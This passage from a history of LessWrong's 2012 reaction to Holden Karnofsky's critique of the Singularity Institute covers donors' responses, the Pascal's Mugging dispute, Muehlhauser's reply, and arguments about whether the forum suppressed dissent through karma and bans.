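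The same commenter thought that relying on prestige defeated the purpose of GiveWell, because if prestige showed where money does the most good, donors would not need a charity evaluator. Another reader replied that donors learn more from a leading epidemiologist who approves of a charity's methods against malaria than from a celebrity photographed with children. By that standard, Thiel's and Kurzweil's endorsements were closer to the celebrity's, at least on the theory of Friendliness, and the Institute still lacked an endorsement from a leading expert on the subject.

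### What donors decided

Most readers who already gave to the Institute seem to have found reasons to continue. One, a donor since 2006, had long shared many of Karnofsky's criticisms and had been surprised that managers did not see obvious problems. This donor thought the Institute's future looked good if the new leadership kept fixing those problems. Muehlhauser said that he had felt uncomfortable asking people for money as an intern in April 2011, but no longer felt that way.

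Another supporter judged the Institute's activities separately. This supporter thought the rationality training was very good and said a planned spin-off would soon let donors fund it separately. The supporter also considered the Summit a success and could help it by buying a ticket. A different commenter warned that money is fungible. If a donor earmarks $10,000 for a project the Institute would have funded anyway, the Institute can move $10,000 of its own money elsewhere, so the gift in effect goes to the general fund. Earmarking changes how much the Institute spends on a project only when the earmarked gifts exceed what it had planned to spend. Giving to a separate organisation avoids this problem, so the spin-off was useful to donors who liked the training but doubted the research.

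Withholding donations also had some support. One reader saw a gap between Karnofsky's specific criticisms and his advice that even donors committed to reducing existential risk give nothing for now. Another supplied the missing reasoning, arguing that if refusing money until the Institute fixes certain problems makes it more likely to fix them, a donor who cares about its mission should refuse and promise to reconsider later. The recent history is poor evidence for this strategy, since the main reforms started eight months before the critique, but it is not good evidence for unconditional giving either. As one commenter pointed out, Muehlhauser and Helm together probably cost less than the summer fellows programme of a few years earlier, so a poorer Institute could have afforded them if it had looked for such people.

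Readers with no attachment to the Institute were harder to win over. One said that nothing in Muehlhauser's list made them more likely to donate, and suspected that the site's many silent readers felt the same. Another, who came to LessWrong mainly for cognitive science and philosophy, had often heard that giving to the Institute was a good idea, but said that Karnofsky had been very persuasive.

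It is unclear whether any of this changed how much money the Institute received. It had struggled to raise money before the critique, and one appeal from the end of 2011 was titled *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. A slow campaign in 2012 would therefore be weak evidence that the critique had put donors off. Good fundraising that year wouldn't rule it out either, because Thiel alone had supplied between a third and a half of the Institute's income in the year before the 2011 interview, and one large donation could hide a drop in small ones.

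### The argument from a tiny chance

Karnofsky still rejected the argument that the stakes justified giving even at a very small chance of success, calling it Pascal's Mugging. He referred readers to two of his earlier posts, the first titled *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. His basic idea was that donors should start from a general expectation of how much good charities do and adjust a very high estimate towards it when the evidence for that estimate is weak.

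One commenter replied that both posts had serious problems, citing objections Carl Shulman had left in the comments and an article by Robin Hanson that strongly criticised the first post. Helm had once complained that the method would make Karnofsky disbelieve any group that claimed to do more good than he thought possible. Karnofsky answered that he wasn't ruling out extraordinary claims but was asking for extraordinary evidence, and that he had told the Institute how it could produce it.

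A reader commenting on Karnofsky's post asked how small the Institute's chance of making the difference was. Pascal's Mugging usually involves probabilities of around one in ten billion, so the label would not fit if the Institute's chance were 1% or even 0.1%. The Institute's leaders also rejected giving because of a minute probability, but they believed that theirs was not minute. Karnofsky thought their work would most likely have no effect and would otherwise be likely to do harm. The quarrel settled little because no rule about tiny probabilities can decide between those two estimates.

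### Muehlhauser's reply in July

Muehlhauser argued for a higher probability in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the expected loss from an existential catastrophe is greater than 10^16 human lives, but he based his argument on the claim that such a catastrophe is plausible this century. He thought AI was the most important of these risks because a Friendly AI could prevent all the others, while success against engineered diseases, for example, would only give humanity more time.

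He again accepted the criticism of the Institute's past competence, and agreed that its arguments were often vague. He disagreed mainly about what donors should do. He wrote that if somebody started a more effective and equally flexible organisation, the Institute should probably close and try to pass on its donors and its best people. But he expected reform to be easier than starting again, because the Institute already had attention, money, staff and years of practice in explaining a cause that reminds people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion. He admitted that its reputation had also suffered somewhat, a problem a new group would not have.

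Muehlhauser compared the Singularity Institute with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which published more and had a university's credibility. The Singularity Institute could do stranger things, such as reaching young mathematicians through Yudkowsky's fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The comparison shows that the two groups were not interchangeable, but not that the Singularity Institute was good at what it did. Karnofsky had already said that being the only group working on a cause is not a good reason to receive funding.

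In his reply in the comments, Karnofsky maintained that the Institute promoted one particular and highly dangerous approach to AI. Even if tool AI turned out to be no safer, he wrote, there might be safer approaches that nobody at the Institute had thought of. He also disagreed with Muehlhauser's statement that rationality only weakly predicts success, and considered it a strong predictor. Neither man offered measurements of this link, though much of the dispute about the organisation depends on it. Ten years of poor management are strong evidence that the staff reason badly only if rationality strongly predicts success.

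The two sides continued their discussion in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), where Yudkowsky described a plan to hold research workshops, gather people who could map the theoretical problems of Friendly AI, and leave community growth as far as possible to CFAR, the rationality group that had split off from MIRI. This partly answered Karnofsky's complaint that the staff spent their time on things unconnected with their goal, but he wanted more detail and asked who was doing what.

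In 2016, Karnofsky explained that he had once assumed AI researchers had good reasons for not worrying about the risks from advanced AI, and had thought the distinction between tools and agents was probably one of them. As he got to know the field, he stopped believing this and came to take the risks much more seriously. The lack of impressive endorsements was therefore weaker evidence against the Institute's argument than he had supposed in 2012.

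## Did the episode show that LessWrong welcomed outside criticism?

Muehlhauser thought it did. When he announced that Karnofsky's post had the highest score in the site's history, he added that he would laugh harder than ever at anyone who called LessWrong "an Eliezer-cult that suppresses dissent". Readers had voted a critique of Yudkowsky's institute above everything he had written on the site.

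The user srdiamond replied that dissent rarely left the Discussion section. Muehlhauser answered by listing five earlier posts and said that many of them were among the most upvoted ever. They included a sceptical post about how much good advanced rationality training does, a post on whether the site's interest in self-improvement was a distraction, Karnofsky's essay on expected value estimates, and Brandon Reinhart's review of the Institute's finances. Only Reinhart's review was directly about the Institute, so the list is better evidence that readers enjoyed criticism of their own habits than that they had often rewarded criticism of it.

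Muehlhauser also offered himself as an example. He had long disagreed with Yudkowsky about several issues fundamental to the Institute, yet Yudkowsky had suggested him as Executive Director. Another commenter thought very few established organisations could have handed control to an untrained intern with almost no outside standing.

One reader, a relative outsider, admired the polite response but said it would have been a harder test if Yudkowsky and another senior member had dismissed the post and others had then persuaded them to change their minds. That did not happen. Muehlhauser had agreed with much of the draft and Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for writing it, so readers who upvoted the post were not defying anyone. Srdiamond added that a hostile reaction from Yudkowsky would have proved his critics right, which gave Yudkowsky a good reason to be gracious whatever he thought.

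Karnofsky had expected a fair hearing. He wrote that the Institute's staff and supporters would overwhelmingly prefer the whole truth about his views to a version that spared their feelings, and he meant this as high praise.

### What the votes measured

A user called tenlier doubted that the post had changed many minds, writing that its points were already "persistently bubbling beneath the surface" of the site and that most people probably regarded it as a great summary of their current views. Muehlhauser quoted this to rebut srdiamond's claim that the community largely didn't know these criticisms. But tenlier's comment also weakens Muehlhauser's case, since upvoting a criticism one already shares takes little open-mindedness.

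Tenlier was at least partly wrong. Some readers said that the post had persuaded them, while others upvoted it and went on disagreeing.

On 14 May a user called private_messaging asked who agreed with Karnofsky. The question drew 106 comments, though the post's score in a later copy is only 3. One reader, whose last donation had gone to a malaria charity that GiveWell recommended, found the first two objections very plausible and saw a good chance that Karnofsky was essentially correct. But the reader didn't accept the suggestion that the Institute should have checked its reasoning before working on its presentation, because explaining ideas clearly is hard and the Institute might just have done it badly. Answers like this show that Karnofsky had real support, but people who comment are a poor sample of people who vote.

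The karma score on Karnofsky's post does not show why readers upvoted it. A reader who liked his manners added one point, and so did a reader who had decided to stop donating. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, an earlier critical post on LessWrong, borrowed a comparison from the blogger Yvain, who had suggested that the brain runs something like LessWrong's karma system. A person allergic to cats takes a couple of points off "cats", and the reasons cannot be recovered from the total afterwards.

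### Who counted as an informed critic?

Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky but annoyed several readers by calling the post the second attempt to mount informed criticism of the Institute, after his own debate with Robin Hanson. Karnofsky had just accused the Institute of being too selective about whose feedback it took seriously. Wei Dai warned that an outsider could take Yudkowsky's remark to mean that the Institute was too arrogant to have taken more than two critics seriously in its history. He would have accepted a statement that criticism was usually poor, but he thought "all except two" was inexcusable.

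Wei Dai pointed out that other people on LessWrong had already made many of Karnofsky's criticisms. Two regulars, cousin_it and Silas Barta, had questioned whether the Institute's rationality techniques worked. Another commenter cited Katja Grace's criticism of the idea of a sudden jump in AI ability, Reinhart's review, and Kaj Sotala's comparison of the Institute with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The same commenter noted that much relevant criticism never mentions the Institute, and that some of it came from speakers at the Institute's own Singularity Summit. The commenter called it a "scurrilous move" to define "informed" so narrowly that almost nobody qualified.

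One exasperated reader argued that if Yudkowsky's count was right, LessWrong had produced almost no competent critics of the organisation its members knew best, and the Institute should abandon the site as a massive failure.

Nick Beckstead thought most presentations of the Institute's views were unclear and incomplete, which made good objections harder to write. He therefore saw a shortage of great critics as a reason for the Institute to improve its arguments. Muehlhauser said he very much agreed. The point is fair, since the group's central case for a sudden jump was scattered through a long debate, but it explains weak criticism better than it explains why Yudkowsky overlooked stronger criticism.

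Part of the explanation may be that Yudkowsky didn't see the criticism. One commenter familiar with the staff guessed that he read very few of the site's discussions about the Institute. Wei Dai had posted his own criticisms in the Discussion section to raise possibilities that the staff might have missed, not to persuade people to stop giving. He was rarely sure that he was right and the staff wrong, and he thought better of their judgement than Karnofsky did. A reader suggested that volunteers, or someone the Institute paid, collect such criticisms on a wiki page.

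Another reader suspected that Karnofsky had held his views before he became "informed" but had been too intimidated to share them, and concluded that the Institute should encourage uninformed criticism too. Karnofsky probably wasn't intimidated, since he had raised his doubts with the Institute's staff in the 2011 interview. But for a long time he gave his technical objections little weight, and a less patient critic might never have returned to them.

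### Why did this critic get a hearing?

Phil Goetz asked in the thread, "Do you have to be outside the community to be taken seriously by it?" He had been making Karnofsky's first objection in posts for years and had raised the second in comments. Editors had never promoted those posts, readers had often voted them down, and nobody from the Institute had replied.

One reader replied that Karnofsky was too important in evidence-based charity for the Institute to ignore. Another said that most of his points had been public for years, some even in the Institute's own FAQs, but that nobody had combined them so well. A third wanted links to Goetz's posts. The second reply is the most favorable to LessWrong. It is plausible, because a long, well-organized essay is more useful to readers than the same objections spread over years of posts, but it doesn't explain why the Institute didn't answer Goetz.

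The AI researcher Richard Loosemore more cynically argued that the Institute treated Karnofsky with deference because he could influence where donations went and it didn't want to lose the money. A reader replied that there was no reason to think even a tenth of the upvotes came from the Institute's staff, and that plenty of LessWrong users opposed donating to it. Another thought it simpler to assume that the apparent fair-mindedness was real than that it was mostly fake. These are good replies to a theory about self-interested staff, but ordinary readers may also have been impressed by Karnofsky's status.

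Four days after the critique, Grognor (2012), in *I Stand by the Sequences*, defended Yudkowsky's essays and praised several other LessWrong writers. One of those writers commented that Karnofsky's post had impressed him much less than it had impressed most of the site, and attributed its "extraordinary affective glow" mainly to Karnofsky's connection with GiveWell. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* had described the opposite effect, in which a speaker with low credibility makes an audience less willing to think about existential risk, whether or not the speaker's claims are true. If credibility affects how audiences receive the Institute's spokesmen, it presumably also affects how they receive its critics.

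Tone also mattered. One reader predicted that LessWrong would have received a post very differently if an expert had written it as bluntly as he felt. Somebody replied that machine learning engineers who scoffed at the Institute would be like a car engineer lecturing the Wright brothers. This reply tends to support the prediction, since it dismisses the imagined expert before he has made an argument.

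### People who kept quiet

Wei Dai was sorry that none of the Institute's research associates had engaged deeply in the debate, even those who regularly commented on LessWrong. He had once declined the Institute's invitation to become an associate, partly because he expected to feel less free to support or criticise it. He didn't blame the Institute for this, but suggested that it tell associates explicitly that they could publicly disagree with its positions, and promise not to blame them if anyone mistook their opinions for official ones.

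One commenter gave only a short summary of his disagreement with Karnofsky because he rarely joined long debates any more, Karnofsky had said he probably wouldn't discuss comments, and a full reply would take a lot of work. The associates may have had similarly ordinary reasons for not commenting, so their silence is weak evidence that they were afraid to speak.

Another part of the thread contains better evidence of fear. Readers were arguing about an old post by a user called Roko, which described how a future superintelligence might blackmail people. Yudkowsky had said, partly in capital letters, that Roko had deleted it himself. Wei Dai then found a copy of the original comment in which Yudkowsky announced that he was banning the post because it might give people nightmares and give distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. Yudkowsky retracted his statement, said he had little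 trust in his memory, and thanked Wei Dai for catching the mistake.

Another user had vividly remembered the same comment but "chickened out" of mentioning it, because the capitals made Yudkowsky seem sure of his facts and unlikely to welcome a correction. Wei Dai found it disconcerting that anyone would hesitate with such clear evidence available. Yudkowsky admitted that he was reluctant to accept how much harder his words could hit people now that he had status in the community. He responded well to the correction, but it took someone of Wei Dai's standing to offer it.

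### Loosemore's charge of suppression

Loosemore called the Institute "a cult-like community in which dissent is ruthlessly suppressed". He said he had raised concerns about its ideas in 2005 and 2006 on SL4, an earlier forum that Yudkowsky controlled. By his account, Yudkowsky denounced him, banned him, and forbade the other members to discuss him. Supporters of the Institute had brought up the denunciation ever since, and LessWrong readers downvoted his comments until they were almost invisible.

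Several people asked for links, and Loosemore's reluctance to give one counted against him with at least one reader, who had offered to start reading wherever he chose. A user called Hul-Gil then read as much of the old debate as survived and concluded that Loosemore mostly knew what he was talking about but seemed somewhat dishonest, or at least extremely imprecise. A former SL4 member thought Yudkowsky had been basically correct but found the ban "more than a little bit disproportionate", because another member had wasted people's time for years without being banned. Somebody replied that that member had never lied about his credentials.

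In a more recent quarrel, Loosemore wrote on Facebook in April 2012 that he had explained on LessWrong how Yudkowsky misunderstood an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. He said all his contributions had gone into the trash within 24 hours. Muehlhauser replied on Facebook that this was false. Readers had voted the comments down, and the site's default settings collapsed comments that scored below −3, but anyone could still open them. Loosemore compared this to members of Congress who shout whenever a particular colleague gets up to speak. A reader rejected the comparison because votes on LessWrong aren't binding and Loosemore could make his case elsewhere.

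Loosemore himself said that Chalmers then turned up and confirmed the misunderstanding, and that nobody buried Chalmers's comments. This fits Goetz's suspicion about status better than it fits a general ban on dissent, although Chalmers may also have been more polite.

Loosemore's ban from SL4 did exclude a critic, and even a reader who sided with Yudkowsky thought it excessive. But it happened on another forum about six years earlier. As one commenter pointed out to Loosemore, Yudkowsky had been unusually hostile to him, so the ban is weak evidence of how Yudkowsky treated critics in general.

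### Can downvotes silence people?

Srdiamond argued that readers ignored dissent until the dissenter got frustrated and broke the site's norms, and then voted it down, though he said nobody deleted it. He said that an editor had moved one of his posts from Main to Discussion that same day, before it had any negative votes. Muehlhauser said that editors rarely did this and that writers normally chose the section themselves.

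The argument about bias soon became an example of how users treated a critic. As evidence of bias, srdiamond cited a comment with almost 800 responses that editors had not promoted. Another user, Rain, downvoted him and pointed out that editors could promote only posts, and that the comment had 32 replies. Srdiamond conceded the mistake, explained that the 781 comments belonged to the post above it, and asked whether Rain would have been so harsh on an ally. Rain replied that a downvote was not severe and that downvotes were meant for correcting false statements.

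Another reader thought complaining about karma was the worst thing a user could do. This reader wrote that readers judge a comment by how well it suits the forum, so a downvoted comment deserves its downvotes by definition. Srdiamond replied that this definition makes it impossible to criticise voters' biases, which a forum about rationality ought to care about. He was right about the logic. If every vote is correct by definition, the record score of Karnofsky's post can't be evidence of good judgement either.

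A third user took srdiamond's side, upvoting several of his comments and downvoting some of Rain's. This user believed that LessWrong treated good arguments fairly whichever side they supported, but that readers let a poor argument pass when they agreed with it and attacked one when they didn't. The user argued that a critic therefore had to be exceptionally clever every time and would eventually stop posting, and proposed explaining each downvote. An opponent replied that this would fill the site with noise, and that a comment at −2 had irritated less than a tenth of one percent of LessWrong.

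Another commenter had often criticised cryonics and LessWrong's enthusiasm for Bayesian statistics and had still received upvotes. In their experience, people who blamed downvotes on their unpopular opinions had usually argued badly or been rude. But they had recently seen two comments, roughly equal in quality and rudeness, with scores of +10 and −7. This is only one example, but it is the kind of double standard that srdiamond's defender described, and the commenter who reported it mostly disagreed with him.

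Readers also argued about who could downvote. LessWrong limited each user's downvotes to four times that user's karma but did not limit upvotes. One critic saw this as control by an elite. Defenders said that it stopped trolls from distorting scores and that very few users reached the limit. But the limit meant that a critic whose own comments scored badly could lose the ability to downvote anyone else's.

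Karnofsky's success doesn't refute this milder complaint. His post was long, careful and courteous, so it met the high standard that srdiamond's side said critics faced.

### The community argues about itself

Grognor was tired of hearing that LessWrong needed better contrarians. He declared that the Sequences had got everything right and asked others who stood by them to say so. He could not understand how Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and found little in them relevant to his arguments, since Grognor estimated that Yudkowsky wrote half of them while thinking about AI. He invited people who disagreed to say so too, but asked them not to give reasons.

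The post drew 250 comments, and a later copy shows a score of 16. The user Jack was sad to see readers upvote something that consisted "entirely of tribal signaling". Others said that a public profession of faith made them uncomfortable, and one commenter joked that it was the most contrarian post in a while. The user wgd defended the post as a counterweight to a few recent critics who hadn't tried to understand the essays.

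Some commenters ignored the request not to argue. Grognor had written that ordinary people could do better than mainstream science by using Bayesian reasoning, and cousin_it asked why they weren't doing better already. Another commenter said oil companies had based billion-dollar decisions on such methods for years, so anyone in that business would be puzzled to hear them called a secret superpower. Grognor later wrote that he regretted the post and hoped it had not entrenched anyone's position, especially his own. He was the Sequences' most loyal defender, so the criticism and his apology suggest that the community did not require loyalty to them.

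The programmer and activist Aaron Swartz, posting as aaronsw, got a rougher reception that August than Karnofsky had. In *A cynical explanation for why rationalists worry about FAI*, he suggested that Friendly AI attracts armchair thinkers because it lets them save the world without getting out of bed, whereas stopping an asteroid would take a lot of practical engineering. One reader called his "mud-slinging posts" nauseating and insisted that LessWrong encouraged competent criticism, but that being critical was not enough. The objection has some force, because guesses about people's motives, which Karnofsky had mostly avoided, can't show that their worry is mistaken.

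*Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* applied Swartz's method to the Institute's opponents. It noted that many people criticised the plan to build a Friendly AI but few agreed on an alternative. Some wanted work on computer security or better laws, and others preferred uploading human minds, raising human intelligence, or building tools that don't act on their own. Still others trusted mainstream AI researchers or thought everyone should stop worrying. People with such different views could hardly have written a joint critique, but they could all upvote Karnofsky's, because his advice to withhold money from the Institute did not depend on their preferred alternative.
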